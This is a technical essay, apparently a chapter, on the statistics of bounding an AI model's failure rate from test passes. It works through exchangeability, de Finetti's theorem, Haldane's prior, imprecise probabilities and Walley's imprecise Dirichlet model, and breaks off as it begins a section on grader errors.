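Whether we treat all patterns or all counts as equally likely, the probability of a pattern depends only on how many inputs fail, not on which ones. The results are therefore *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect their probability. Independent tests with the same known failure rate are exchangeable, but so are some dependent ones. When all counts are equally likely, for example, each failure we observe makes it more likely that the next input will fail.

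Fortini and Petrone (2024) stress in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that exchangeability is a judgement about what the assessor knows, not a physical property of the sequence. Their example is an urn with a fixed but unknown mix of white and coloured balls. An observer who thinks the order of the draws carries no information will reason as if someone had first chosen the mix at random, although nobody did.

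Bruno de Finetti proved that this is true in general. If an assessor judges an infinite sequence of results to be exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution μ over failure rates such that, for every n and k, the probability of k failures in the first n tests is

C(n, k) × ∫ p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) dμ(p), for p from 0 to 1.

The assessor's beliefs are the same as if there were an unknown failure rate p with prior μ, and each input failed independently with probability p. Such an assessor is certain that the observed failure rate will converge to some limit, and μ describes their beliefs about that limit. Treating every failure count as equally likely corresponds to a uniform μ, while treating every pattern of failures as equally likely corresponds to a μ with all its weight on p = 1/2.

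De Finetti's formula does not always hold for a finite pool. Suppose a pool holds two inputs, and the assessor knows that exactly one of them fails but not which. The two results are exchangeable, and the probability that both inputs fail is zero. Under the formula, that probability is the average of p², which is zero only if p is certain to be zero. But then neither input would fail.

In the theorem's version for finite pools, the assessor reasons as if someone had chosen the number of failing inputs from a prior and the tester had then drawn inputs at random without replacement. The infinite formula is a good approximation when the tests are a small part of the pool. Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1980 that for m tests from a pool of N inputs, some prior in the infinite formula gives every event a probability within 4m/N of the right one. For 100 tests, the error is at most 4 percentage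 points with a pool of 10,000 and at most 0.04 percentage points with a pool of a million.

De Finetti's theorem shows that a prior exists but doesn't determine which one. In the 1920s, the philosopher W. E. Johnson narrowed the choice for exchangeable sequences with at least three kinds of result. He assumed that every finite sequence has positive probability, and that the chance of kind j coming next depends only on the number of tests, n, and the number of times that kind has occurred, n_j. Under these conditions, either the assessor never learns from the results or the chance is (n_j + k_j) / (n + k), where the k_j are positive constants that sum to k. Johnson's result doesn't determine those constants, so it can't be used to choose between 1/12 and 2/13. De Finetti's theorem also can't show that the assessor was right to treat the inputs as exchangeable.

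### Can tests show that no untested input fails?

An assessor may want to claim that no untested input fails, which is stronger than claiming that the failure rate is low. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next N inputs all pass after n passes is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1), as in the previous section. This chance falls towards zero as N grows. After 1,000 passes, the next million inputs have only a 0.1% chance of all passing.

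Augustus De Morgan discussed this result in 1847. If 100 instances fit a generalisation and 1,000 more remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all of them fitting it. He found this contrary to common sense, and explained that such calculations give only a minimum probability that all the instances fit, which other knowledge can raise. Carnap's rule also gives every universal law a probability of zero in an infinite universe. He didn't think this mattered much, because an engineer who calls a law reliable is relying on it for one bridge, or for every bridge built in the next thousand years, but not for an infinite number of cases.

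The zero comes from the prior. For an endless sequence of inputs, "no input fails" corresponds to a failure rate of exactly 0, and a uniform prior gives every single value of p a probability of zero. No number of passes can raise it. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave p = 0 a prior probability of its own. He put half of the prior there and, in the simplest version, spread the other half evenly over all rates. If p = 0, n passes in a row are certain. Under the uniform half, they have probability 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability that p = 0 after n passes is therefore

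(1/2) / (1/2 + (1/2) × 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

After ten passes, there is an 11/12 chance that the model will never fail. It fails on the next input only if the failure rate p is not 0 (probability 1/12) and it then fails on that input (also 1/12 in that case), so the probability of failure is 1/144. The rule of succession gives 1/12 for the same probability.

The starting weight of one half has a large effect. More generally, if the prior probability of p = 0 is q, the next input fails with probability (1 − q) / ((n + 2)(nq + 1)). (Wagenmakers and colleagues found that Haldane's printed formula had 1 in place of 1 − q.) After 1,000 passes:

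| Prior probability that p = 0 | Probability that p = 0 after 1,000 passes | Chance that the next input fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 1,002 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 in 2,006 |
| 1% | 91% | 1 in 11,133 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,004,004 |

With Haldane's prior, the next input's chance of failing after a thousand passes is about one in a million. The 95% upper bound in the previous section falls that low only after three million passes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the half of the prior that Haldane put on a failure rate of zero.

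Harold Jeffreys proposed essentially the same rule for finite populations a year later. He divided the prior equally between three possibilities: all members of the population have a property, none do, or some but not all do. In testing, one pass rules out the possibility that every input fails, and the rest of the prior works much like Haldane's.

One failure rules out p = 0. If an assessor with Haldane's prior sees 1,000 passes and then a failure, the next input's chance of failing rises from about one in a million to 2/1,003, or about one in 500. The rule of succession gives the same figure, as if the assessor had put no prior probability on p = 0.

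The prior probability of zero failures therefore needs its own evidence. Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program has no faults. This is harder to argue for a language model that samples its words at random, because even very bad outputs usually have some small probability.

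## Is having no reason to tell cases apart the same as knowing they are alike?

An assessor may treat two inputs the same way because the assessor knows of no difference between them, or because there is evidence that the model handles them alike. A single probability distribution would give the same numbers in both cases. In *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry*, de Cooman and Miranda (2008) argue that these are different states of belief, that the principle of indifference goes wrong by confusing them, and that sets of probabilities can distinguish them.

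### Two coins and two inputs

Suppose Ruth is about to toss a coin she knows nothing about. It may be fair, heavily loaded or even two-headed. Tom has a coin too, but he knows that both the coin and the way he tosses it are perfectly symmetrical. Someone offers each of them a choice between two bets. The heads bet wins €1 on heads and loses €1 on tails, and the tails bet does the reverse.

If Ruth gives heads a single probability q, the heads bet is worth 2q − 1 euros to her on average, and the tails bet is worth 1 − 2q. Nothing she knows favours either side, so her probability should stay the same if heads and tails trade places, which is only true of q = 1/2. Tom also arrives at 1/2, from what he knows about his coin, so both bets are worth zero euros on average to each of them.

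But suppose someone offers them a cent to exchange one bet for the other. Tom is *indifferent* between the bets, so he takes the cent, and he would exchange them back for another cent. Ruth is *undecided*. She has no reason to prefer either bet, and a cent is too little to decide between them when the coin may have two tails. With q = 1/2, however, she has to take it. A single probability always makes one bet better than the other or makes them equally good, so it can't represent indecision. The idea goes back to the statistician Peter Walley, who warned in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities against mistaking a lack of reasons to tell cases apart for evidence that they are alike.

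The same problem arises with two untested inputs, A and B. One bet pays €1 if A fails and B passes, and the other pays €1 if B fails and A passes. Tom knows that A and B are copies of the same letter with different house numbers. Ruth knows only their labels, so as far as she knows, A could be a greeting and B a tax return, or the other way round.

Let a be the probability that only A fails, and b the probability that only B fails. If Ruth has a single distribution and it must stay the same when A and B are swapped, then a = b, which is the definition of exchangeability for two inputs. She therefore treats the inputs as exchangeable without any evidence that the model handles them alike.

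### Buying and selling prices

De Cooman and Miranda let Ruth be undecided by describing beliefs as the bets a person would accept. A *gamble* is any reward, possibly negative, that depends on an uncertain outcome. It is *desirable* to an assessor who would accept it. A rational assessor accepts gambles that can't lose and rejects gambles that can lose but never win. Someone who accepts two gambles should also accept them together, and should accept either one at larger or smaller stakes.

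An assessor would buy a gamble at any price below its *lower prevision*, would sell it at any price above its *upper prevision*, and is undecided at prices in between. At exactly the lower or upper prevision, they may or may not trade. If the gamble pays €1 when some event happens and nothing otherwise, the two previsions are the event's lower and upper probabilities. The two previsions are equal for an assessor with a single probability distribution and differ for any other assessor.

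These prices are equivalent to a set of distributions. The lower prevision is the gamble's smallest average payoff across the distributions in the set, and the upper prevision is the largest. If no distribution fits an assessor's prices, someone can combine bets the assessor would accept so that the assessor is certain to lose money.

### Weak and strong invariance

A set of distributions is *weakly invariant* if swapping A and B in any member gives a distribution that is also in the set. This represents beliefs that treat A and B symmetrically. The set is *strongly invariant* if swapping A and B leaves every member unchanged, which represents a belief that A and B are themselves symmetric.

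The definitions can also be written as prices. Let f be a gamble on the results of A and B, let f* be the same gamble with A and B swapped, and let L be the lower prevision. Then

- weak invariance: L(f*) = L(f) for every f;
- strong invariance: L(f − f*) = 0 for every f.

The weak condition means the assessor would pay the same amount for either gamble. The strong condition means they would exchange one for the other in return for any payment, however small. When the set has only one member, the two conditions are the same, so a single distribution can't distinguish Ruth from Tom.

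Here are three models of the results of A and B. The vacuous model contains every distribution. The fair model contains only the distribution that gives each of the four patterns of passes and failures a probability of 1/4. The third model averages the prices of the other two.

| Model | Buying price, "only A fails" | Selling price, "only A fails" | Payment needed to exchange it for "only B fails" |
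|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | €0 | €1 | €1 |
| Half vacuous, half fair | €0.125 | €0.625 | €0.50 |
| Fair | €0.25 | €0.25 | Any positive sum |

In each model, the prices for "only B fails" are the same as those for "only A fails". All three models are weakly invariant, but only the fair model is strongly invariant. With the vacuous model, the assessor might be exchanging a bet that is certain to win for one that is certain to lose, so the exchange is safe only if the assessor receives a full euro for making it.

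For a single coin toss, de Cooman and Miranda show that every weakly invariant model is a mixture of a fair-coin model and complete ignorance. If the fair-coin model has weight ε, the probability of heads ranges from ε/2 to 1 − ε/2. Treating heads and tails symmetrically doesn't determine ε, but believing that the coin is symmetrical requires ε = 1. Someone who treats the six faces of a die symmetrically may give each face the same lower probability, anywhere from 0 to 1/6. Zero represents complete ignorance, and 1/6 represents a belief that the die is fair.

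### What complete ignorance requires

Many models are weakly invariant, so de Cooman and Miranda look for a further condition that picks out complete ignorance. They consider every way of relabelling the outcomes, including relabellings that merge several outcomes into one, and prove that only the vacuous model is weakly invariant under all of them.

Suppose an assessor accepts a gamble that loses €1 if only B fails. One relabelling sends every outcome to "only B fails", which turns the gamble into a certain loss of €1. Weak invariance would require the assessor to accept that certain loss too. A completely ignorant assessor can therefore accept only gambles that never lose, which are the gambles the vacuous model accepts.

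Walley reached the same result for finite lists of outcomes from a condition that many people will find more natural than requiring ignorance to survive merging outcomes. His condition is that the lower probability of an event shouldn't depend on which other possibilities are listed. If a list has n outcomes and the assessor treats them symmetrically, no single outcome can have a lower probability above 1/n. Since the lower probability has to be the same for lists of every length, it can only be zero. The vacuous model also avoids the previous section's problem with mild and severe failures, because it gives failure a probability of 0 to 1 however the grader divides up the results.

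The drawback is that a vacuous model never learns from data. After 10,000 passes, its lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next input fails are still 0 and 1. De Cooman and Miranda see this as confirming the mathematician Robert Leslie Ellis's 1844 remark that nothing comes from nothing.

Strong invariance, by contrast, is impossible if it has to hold under every relabelling. Invariance when every outcome is relabelled "both pass" would require the assessor to be certain that both inputs pass, and invariance when every outcome is relabelled "both fail" would require certainty that both fail. Anyone who held both beliefs could be made to lose money whatever the outcome. However, strongly invariant models always exist for a finite group of rearrangements, such as all the ways to reorder 1,000 inputs.

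They may not exist for an infinite list. Suppose an assessor has an endless numbered list of prompts and wants to treat them all as alike when predicting which one a user will send next. Take every third prompt on the list, starting with the first. Both this group and the rest of the list are endless, so some rearrangement makes them trade places, and strong invariance then gives each a probability of 1/2. But the same argument applies to every third prompt starting with the second, and again starting with the third. The three groups don't overlap, yet their probabilities add up to 3/2. (De Finetti's theorem for endless sequences of results avoids this problem, because exchangeability only involves reordering finitely many results at a time.)

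### What it takes to believe that inputs are exchangeable

*Exchangeable Lower Previsions* (de Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2008) applies strong invariance to sequences of results. An assessor judges the inputs exchangeable if, for any positive payment, however small, they would trade any gamble on the results for the same gamble with the inputs reordered. This is true exactly when every distribution in the assessor's set is exchangeable in de Finetti's sense. Walley used the term *permutability* for the weaker condition that reordering the inputs leaves only the set as a whole unchanged.

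De Cooman and colleagues prove that de Finetti's theorem also holds for sets of distributions. The assessor needs only a set of distributions for the number of failing inputs if the pool is finite, or a set of priors for the failure rate p if the sequence is endless.

An assessor can be sure that A and B are alike while having no idea whether they fail. The least committal exchangeable model contains every distribution in which "only A fails" and "only B fails" are equally likely (a = b). Like the vacuous model, it allows A's probability of failure to be anywhere from 0 to 1. But the probability that *only* A fails can't exceed 1/2, since "only B fails" has the same probability and the two can't both happen. In a pool of 1,000 exchangeable inputs, the probability that one particular input is the only failure can't exceed 1/1,000.

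That limit makes a large difference when we use tests to predict whether an untested input will fail. Suppose there are 1,001 inputs, and an assessor will say only that there is at least a 10% chance that none of them fail. A tester then runs 1,000 of them, and they all pass.

If the assessor's beliefs are only weakly invariant, the set includes a distribution that puts the other 90% on the untested input being the single failure. Under that distribution the 1,000 passes were certain, so they are no evidence against it, and the untested input could still have a 90% chance of failing. The set is symmetric because it contains a similar distribution for each of the other inputs, but the tests have ruled those out.

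If the assessor judges the inputs exchangeable, the 90% has to be shared equally among all 1,001 inputs. The untested one gets at most 0.9/1,001, and after the passes its chance of failing is at most

(0.9/1,001) / (0.9/1,001 + 0.1) = 0.9/101, or about 0.9%.

The tests and the 10% belief are the same in both cases. The upper limit falls from 90% to 0.9% only because the assessor has added a belief that the untested input is like the others. De Cooman and Miranda make the same criticism of Laplace's rule of succession, arguing that it follows from a particular exchangeable prior that ignorance alone can't justify.

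Exchangeability alone doesn't produce learning either. Without the 10% belief, the exchangeable assessor's range for the last input would still be 0 to 1, because the set would include distributions that rule out a pool with no failures. The imprecise Dirichlet model, covered in the next section, adds enough structure for the range to narrow. It applies strong invariance to the order of the inputs and weak invariance to the kinds of result.

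De Cooman and Miranda proved that the remaining inputs stay exchangeable after some have been tested, provided the assessor would have bet on the observed results beforehand at some positive price. But an assessor with no opinion about the number of failures wouldn't pay anything for a bet on a clean run, so the proof doesn't cover that result. *Exchangeability and Sets of Desirable Gambles* (de Cooman and Quaeghebeur, 2009) points out that an update may destroy exchangeability under the earlier definition, and gives a stricter definition that guarantees it is preserved. The assessor must accept trading a gamble for its reordered version when the trade is combined with *any* gamble they already find desirable, even one that pays only in rare outcomes. The earlier definition required this only when the trade came with a fixed payment.

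### Random sampling and convenient benchmarks

Where could evidence that inputs are alike come from? A tester can create the symmetry by choosing the inputs at random. Suppose Ruth still knows nothing about A and B, but she tosses a fair coin to decide which one to run first. The probability that the first run fails and the second passes is

(1/2) × a + (1/2) × b = (a + b)/2.

The probability that the first run passes and the second fails is also (a + b)/2. Ruth doesn't know how A and B compare, so she can be undecided between bets on them. She can still be indifferent between bets on the first run and the second, because she knows those two probabilities are equal whatever a and b are.

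The same reasoning applies to a tester who draws 1,000 inputs independently from the use distribution. If the next user's request also comes from that distribution, it could just as well have been one of the tests. The tester doesn't need to know anything about what the inputs contain.

The symmetry applies to the draws, not to particular inputs the tester has already looked at. If all 1,000 draws happen to be short prompts, a tester who notices this has a reason to expect a different result on a long one. The symmetry also disappears if users start sending other kinds of requests after the tests.

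*Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem'* (2015) starts from the premise that any quantitative link between a sample and its population depends on a model of the sampling process. It assumes that the sampling is "ignorable", which roughly means that how cases entered the sample gives no further information about the results.

That is hard to assume for most benchmarks. Nobody randomly sampled the competition problems and programming tasks mentioned earlier from the requests users send to a model. Benchmark authors tend to choose questions that are available, have answers they can check, and are hard enough to distinguish between models. Any of these criteria could be related to how often the model fails.

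A developer who has no idea whether users' requests are easier or harder than the benchmark questions is in Ruth's position, which supports only weak invariance. If the 1,000 passes in the example above came from a benchmark and the remaining input is a user's request, the developer can't claim the 0.9% limit without some evidence that the request resembles the benchmark questions.

Evidence can also come from sources other than random sampling. De Cooman and colleagues, following Walley, say that people judge results exchangeable when they have evidence that similar processes produce them. A developer who builds a benchmark by rewriting logged requests has some evidence of this kind. So does a developer who finds that the model has similar failure rates on the benchmark and on a random sample of real requests, although the random sample would then be the better basis for an estimate.

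The inputs may also be alike only within groups. De Cooman and Miranda consider a die whose odd faces are alike and whose even faces are alike, with no known relation between odd and even. Similarly, suppose that exactly one of six inputs fails, and that three are benchmark questions and three are users' requests. If all six are alike, each has a 1/6 chance of failing. If they are alike only within each group, each benchmark question has probability α/3 of failing and each request has probability (1 − α)/3, where α is the probability that the failing input is a benchmark question and can be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that a particular request fails can then be anything from 0 to 1/3.

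### The precise Bayesian's reply

A Bayesian who uses a single distribution can accept much of this and still see no need for sets of distributions. On this view, exchangeability is a judgement that an assessor makes about a particular problem, not something that follows from ignorance, and it may well be reasonable. Bernardo and Smith, in *Bayesian Theory*, hold that anyone who wants quantitative coherence has to start from degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. They replace full exchangeability with various forms of *partial exchangeability* when the cases fall into different samples or have different known features.

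Non-Bayesians make this kind of judgement too. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993) argue in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis* that judgements of similarity are more basic than judgements of probability and are central to all statistical work, including work that doesn't use probabilities. If they are right, someone who refuses to make any judgements of similarity can't use test results to predict anything.

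A single distribution can also represent the difference between Ruth and Tom once there is more than one toss. If Ruth starts with a uniform prior over her coin's bias, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and 2/3 on the second if the first lands heads, while Tom stays at 1/2. A Bayesian can treat the benchmark similarly, using independent uniform priors for the failure rate on benchmark questions and the failure rate on users' requests. Swapping the two groups as a whole leaves this distribution unchanged, so it favours neither. But after 1,000 passes on the benchmark, it still gives a user's request a 1/2 chance of failing, whereas treating all the inputs as exchangeable under a uniform prior would give 1/1,002.

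This is a good answer to the objection that precise Bayesians have to treat benchmark questions and real requests as alike. It doesn't fully answer de Cooman and Miranda, because Ruth still has to take the cent on the first toss. Likewise, a developer with the two independent priors has to be indifferent between betting that the benchmark is harder and betting that users' requests are harder, despite knowing nothing about either. How much that matters depends on whether an assessor who has to act can reasonably remain undecided, which a later section discusses.

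De Cooman and Miranda also point out that their distinction depends on what the set of distributions represents. Some Bayesians use a set because they think one distribution correctly describes their beliefs but they haven't been able to identify it. If the evidence is symmetric, the correct distribution must be symmetric, and so must every candidate for it. The set is then strongly invariant whether the symmetry comes from knowledge or from ignorance. Weak invariance is a separate option only if the set directly describes which bets the assessor would accept. So an analyst who tries several exchangeable priors to see how much the answer changes has tested the choice of prior but still assumed exchangeability.

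That assumption can be hard to believe if taken literally. One objection in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a discussion on a statistics blog, is that the assumption commits people in advance to ignoring the order of their observations. Suppose a model passes 900 tests and then fails the next 100. Under exchangeability and a uniform prior, the next input has a 10.1% chance of failing, the same as if the 100 failures had been scattered among the passes. Most testers would suspect that something had changed after the 900th test and would expect another failure. The objector still thinks exchangeability can be useful in an analysis, much as non-Bayesian statisticians find it useful to assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. But a tester who would react to such a run doesn't believe that order is irrelevant, and should check the order of the results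 before relying on the count.

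## How can a range of failure probabilities narrow as tests accumulate?

An assessor who judges the inputs exchangeable still needs a set of priors for the failure rate p. With no evidence about p, the natural choice is the vacuous set, which contains every prior, but the range of failure probabilities it gives never narrows (see the previous section). However many tests the model passes, the set contains priors that those passes barely change.

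A prior that puts all its weight on p = 0.99 stays the same after 10,000 passes in a row. A model with that failure rate would pass them all with probability 10^−20,000. This isn't zero, so Bayes' rule still applies, but the prior gives no weight to any other value of p. Under this prior, the next input therefore still has a 99% chance of failing. The set contains a similar prior for every rate below 1, so the upper probability stays at 1. The prior with all its weight on p = 0 keeps the lower probability at 0.

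Excluding priors that put all their weight on a single value isn't enough to narrow the range. Suppose every remaining prior splits its weight between p = 0.99 and p = 0, with some on each. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of p = 0 by 100, so enough passes will shift almost all of any one prior's weight to p = 0. But the starting weight on p = 0 can be arbitrarily small. A prior that began with 10^−30,000 on p = 0 still gives the next input a 99% chance of failing after 10,000 passes. To learn anything, the assessor has to restrict the set further.

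### The imprecise Dirichlet model

*Inferences from Multinomial Data* (Walley, 1996) considers how to predict the colour of the next marble from a bag whose contents are completely unknown. It proposes a set of priors, the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, that is vacuous about the next result but not about everything else. This combination is known as *near-ignorance*.

With only passes and failures, the model uses Beta priors, which work like imagined earlier tests. It fixes the total number of imagined tests at s but allows every possible division of them between failures and passes. If t is the share that are failures, each prior has st imagined failures and s(1 − t) imagined passes, where t can be anything between 0 and 1. Before any testing, the next input fails with probability t, so the range is 0 to 1. After k failures in n tests, the probability is

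(k + st) / (n + s).

As t goes from 0 to 1, this goes from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

| Tests | Failures | Range for the next input, s = 1 | Range for the next input, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% to 50% | 0% to 67% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% to 9.1% | 0% to 16.7% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 0.99% | 0% to 1.96% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% to 0.10% | 0% to 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% to 1.10% | 1.00% to 1.20% |

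The width of the range is s/(n + s), however many tests fail. But the range isn't a margin of error. After ten failures in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on p is 1.69%, above the 1.10% in the last row.

The model can learn because fixing s adds an assumption about how the results are related. Mangili and Benavoli (2013), in *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex*, give the largest average value of p(1 − p) that the model allows before testing, which is s/(4(s + 1)). The probability that the first two results differ is twice this average, so with s = 1 it is at most 1/4, whereas a vacuous set of priors for p would allow up to 1/2. An assessor who uses s = 1 is therefore at least 75% sure, before any testing, that the first two inputs will both pass or both fail, but has no idea which.

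### Why s is usually 1 or 2

A larger s gives a wider range, which always contains the range for any smaller s. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, interprets s as the number of tests needed to halve the initial width. There would be no caution at s = 0, and the model becomes vacuous as s grows without limit. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2.

The main argument for setting s to at least 1 is that it reconciles Bayesian and frequentist answers. In 1964, the statistician Thatcher found that no single prior gives limits for future results that always match the frequentist confidence limits. The upper limit for the number of failures matches the one from a prior with one imagined failure and no imagined passes, while the lower limit matches the one from a prior with one imagined pass and no imagined failures. These priors are the two extremes of the model with s = 1. Walley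 later found that the model's intervals for p coincide with the Clopper–Pearson intervals, as de Cooman (2014) recalled in a message to a colleague. After 1,000 passes and no failures, the most pessimistic prior gives a posterior with 95% of its probability below 0.299%, which is exactly the bound from the rule for clean runs.

Bernard also gives an example of how stopping plans affect the results. Suppose a model passes eight tests and fails two, and the tester wants to know whether the failure rate is at least 50%. The frequentist p-value depends on whether the tester planned to stop after ten tests, at the eighth pass or at the second failure. It also depends on whether the calculation includes results exactly as extreme as the one observed. Across these choices, the p-value ranges from 11/1,024 (1.1%) to 56/1,024 (5.5%). With s = 1, the lower and upper probabilities that the failure rate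 is at least 50% are also 1.1% and 5.5%, but they don't depend on the stopping plan.

The argument for setting s to 2 comes from tests with many possible results, such as a grader that scores each answer on a long scale. One reasonable Bayesian prior treats every value of the average score as equally likely, and Bernard shows that the model includes this prior only if s is at least 2. He regards the choice between 1 and 2 as unsettled. When tests have found no failures, choosing 2 instead of 1 roughly doubles the upper probability of failure.

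### One more input and a million more

Whether 1,000 passes leave a narrow range depends on which probability the assessor wants. With s = 1, the probability that the next input fails is between 0 and 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The range is much wider for the probability of at least one failure in the next million inputs.

The most optimistic prior has no imagined failures, so it gives this event a probability of 0. The most pessimistic has one imagined failure and no imagined passes. After n real passes, it gives the next input an n/(n + 1) chance of passing. If that input passes, the one after it has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance, and so on. When we multiply these fractions together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance that the next m inputs all pass is

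n / (n + m).

With n = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000, this is 0.000999, so the probability of at least one failure can be anything from 0 to 0.999.

The uniform prior gives 99.9% and Haldane's prior gives about 0.1%, near opposite ends of this range. An assessor who reports only one of these numbers hides how much of it comes from the prior.

Bernard uses a similar example against the common claim that all reasonable priors agree once the sample is large. With s = 1, the probability that p exceeds 0.1% after 100 passes ranges from 0 to 90.5%. (His slide mistakenly gives this range for the opposite event.) A hundred passes are likely whether p is zero or 0.1%, so they are weak evidence for either value over the other. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 passes to bring the upper probability down to 5%.

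### Splitting failures into kinds

Three principles motivate Walley's model. The previous section used the first two to single out the vacuous model. Under the *symmetry principle*, swapping the possible results doesn't change an ignorant assessor's beliefs. Under the *embedding principle*, an event's prior probability doesn't depend on which other possibilities are listed. The *representation invariance principle* extends this to beliefs after testing, so the assessor's conclusions about an event shouldn't depend on how finely the tester sorted the results.

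Under a single prior with one imagined result of each kind, splitting "failure" into mild and severe raised the chance of failure after ten passes from 1/12 to 2/13. Walley's model avoids this because the total number of imagined results, s, stays the same however many kinds there are. With s = 1, the one imagined result can be divided among passes, mild failures and severe failures in any proportions. The two kinds of failure can together make up anything from none to all of it, so the probability that the next input fails still runs from 0 to 1/11, as it would with ten kinds of failure.

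The probability of a mild failure also ranges from 0 to 1/11, as does the probability of a severe one. The upper probability of a failure of either kind is still 1/11, not 2/11, because no single prior gives the whole imagined result to both kinds.

De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007), in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability*, asked which other ways of predicting the next result have these properties. They required the price of a bet to depend only on its possible payoffs and how often each would have occurred in the tests so far. Before the first test, the vacuous model is again the only one that meets this requirement.

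After the first test, the assessor has more freedom and can even keep the vacuous range, from 0 to 1, forever. At the other extreme, only one method gives a single probability from then on, the observed failure frequency k/n. After one pass, this method gives the next input no chance of failing. De Cooman and colleagues show that this is consistent only with being certain in advance that every result will be the same.

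A compromise is to give a weight ε to the observed frequency, k failures in n tests, and the rest to the vacuous model, which allows any probability from 0 to 1. The probability of failure then ranges from εk/n to εk/n + (1 − ε), and ε can change with the number of tests. In Walley's model, ε = n/(n + s), so with s = 1 the observed frequency has a weight of 1/2 after one test and 99.9% after a thousand. Mixtures like this are the most cautious methods available to an assessor who has decided, for each n, the lowest probability to give an event that has happened once in n tests. But exchangeability restricts how ε can change, and an assessor whose range is still 0 to 1 after the first test must keep that range however many tests follow.

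Two further properties distinguish Walley's model from the other mixtures. One concerns how the lower probability changes over time. Suppose the assessor works out what the lower probability of failure will be after one more test, and averages the two possible values as pessimistically as the model allows for someone betting on failure. In Walley's model, the average is exactly today's lower probability. (The vacuous model also has this property.)

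The other property is *specificity*. Suppose 100 tests produced 96 passes, three mild failures and one severe failure. If the tester learns that the next input fails but not how badly, the probability that the failure is severe ranges from 1/5 to 2/5 with s = 1. The four failures alone would give the same range, so the 96 passes have no effect. That seems right if the tester knows nothing about how passes and failures are related.

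De Cooman and colleagues left open whether any methods outside this family of mixtures meet their requirements. Mangili and Benavoli later constructed a different set of priors whose range for an event also doesn't depend on how the results are sorted into categories. After k failures in n tests, the range runs from (k − s)/n to (k + s)/n, cut off at 0 and 1. With s = 1 and ten failures in 1,000 tests, the range is 0.9% to 1.1%, compared with 1.0% to 1.1% in Walley's model. For the same s, their model is always at least as cautious as Walley's, and with s = 1 its range still runs from 0 to 1 after the first test.

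### A wheel instead of a prior

Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, propose an alternative that needs neither a prior nor a value for s, as part of a general approach they call *nonparametric predictive inference*. They imagine a wheel on which each possible result occupies one continuous segment of unknown size. Each observation is a line drawn from its center to its edge, so n observations divide the wheel into n slices. The next observation is equally likely to fall into any slice, which is their version of exchangeability.

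Walley's example had six marbles: three blue, two green and one red. Lines of the same colour have to be next to each other, so the order around the wheel is blue, blue, blue, green, green, red. The two slices between blue lines must be blue, and the slice between the green lines must be green. The other three slices lie between lines of different colours, and nobody knows where in each slice the colour changes. Red could fill both slices next to its line or almost none of either, so its probability runs from 0 to 2/6.

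| Next marble | Walley, s = 1 | Walley, s = 2 | Coolen and Augustin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (3 drawn) | 3/7 to 4/7 | 3/8 to 5/8 | 2/6 to 4/6 |
| Green (2 drawn) | 2/7 to 3/7 | 2/8 to 4/8 | 1/6 to 3/6 |
| Red (1 drawn) | 1/7 to 2/7 | 1/8 to 3/8 | 0 to 2/6 |
| A particular new colour, such as purple | 0 to 1/7 | 0 to 2/8 | 0 to 1/6 |
| Any new colour | 0 to 1/7 | 0 to 2/8 | 0 to 3/6 |

Purple can fill only one of the three border slices, because each colour has a single segment. Several new colours together could fill all three.

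The two approaches give nearly the same range when every test passes. If 1,000 inputs all pass, the wheel gives a failure probability of 0 to 1/1,000, and Walley's model with s = 1 gives 0 to 1/1,001. The ranges can differ greatly for the probability that the next failure will be of a kind the tests haven't found. After six failures, Walley's model with s = 1 gives 0 to 1/7, whatever kinds the six were. The wheel gives 0 to 1/6 if they were all of one kind, but 0 to 1 if they were of six different kinds.

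### Is the model cautious enough?

Coolen and Augustin list objections that statisticians raised in the discussion published with Walley's paper, some of which Walley shared. One objection is that a single observation changes the model's probabilities too much. After one marble of any colour, the probability that the next is the same colour is at least 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. Several discussants found these values surprisingly high. On the wheel, a colour's lower probability stays at 0 until that colour has appeared twice.

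A larger s would reduce the problem, but the range would narrow more slowly. With s = 9, the lower probability after one marble would be only 1/10, but reaching a given upper probability of failure would take nine times as many passes as with s = 1. The objection also matters less for a tester with a thousand results than for someone with one marble.

The other objections concern information the model doesn't use. Its range for a colour depends only on how often that colour has appeared and on the total number of draws. It treats "purple" and "any new colour" alike, and the number of colours seen so far doesn't affect either range. No method can avoid these features and keep representation invariance in the strong form that de Cooman and colleagues study. They prove that, under any method with that property, an event's lower probability depends only on the number of tests and the number of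 times the event has occurred.

Coolen and Augustin therefore reject the invariance principle. They think a more detailed record should produce more imprecision, because it spreads the same observations over more categories. Suppose 1,000 tests produce 998 passes, one mild failure and one severe failure. If the tester records both as failures, the wheel gives the next input a probability of failing between 0.1% and 0.3%. If the tester keeps the two kinds separate, the lower probability falls to 0. Walley's model with s = 1 gives 0.2% to 0.3% either way. Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that Walley's model can incorporate prior judgements and be used to draw inferences about p, while theirs only predicts future observations.

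For the overall failure rate, I find invariance more persuasive, because two testers with the same failures shouldn't reach different lower bounds when one uses finer labels. But six failures of six different kinds are a reason to expect a seventh kind, and a model that ignores this is poorly suited to estimating what the tests have missed.

### When the grader makes mistakes

So far the grader has been right every time. Call the probability that it flags a real failure its *detection rate*, d, and the probability that it flags an acceptable output its *false-alarm rate*, e. It then flags a random output with probability

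r = d × p + e × (1 − p).

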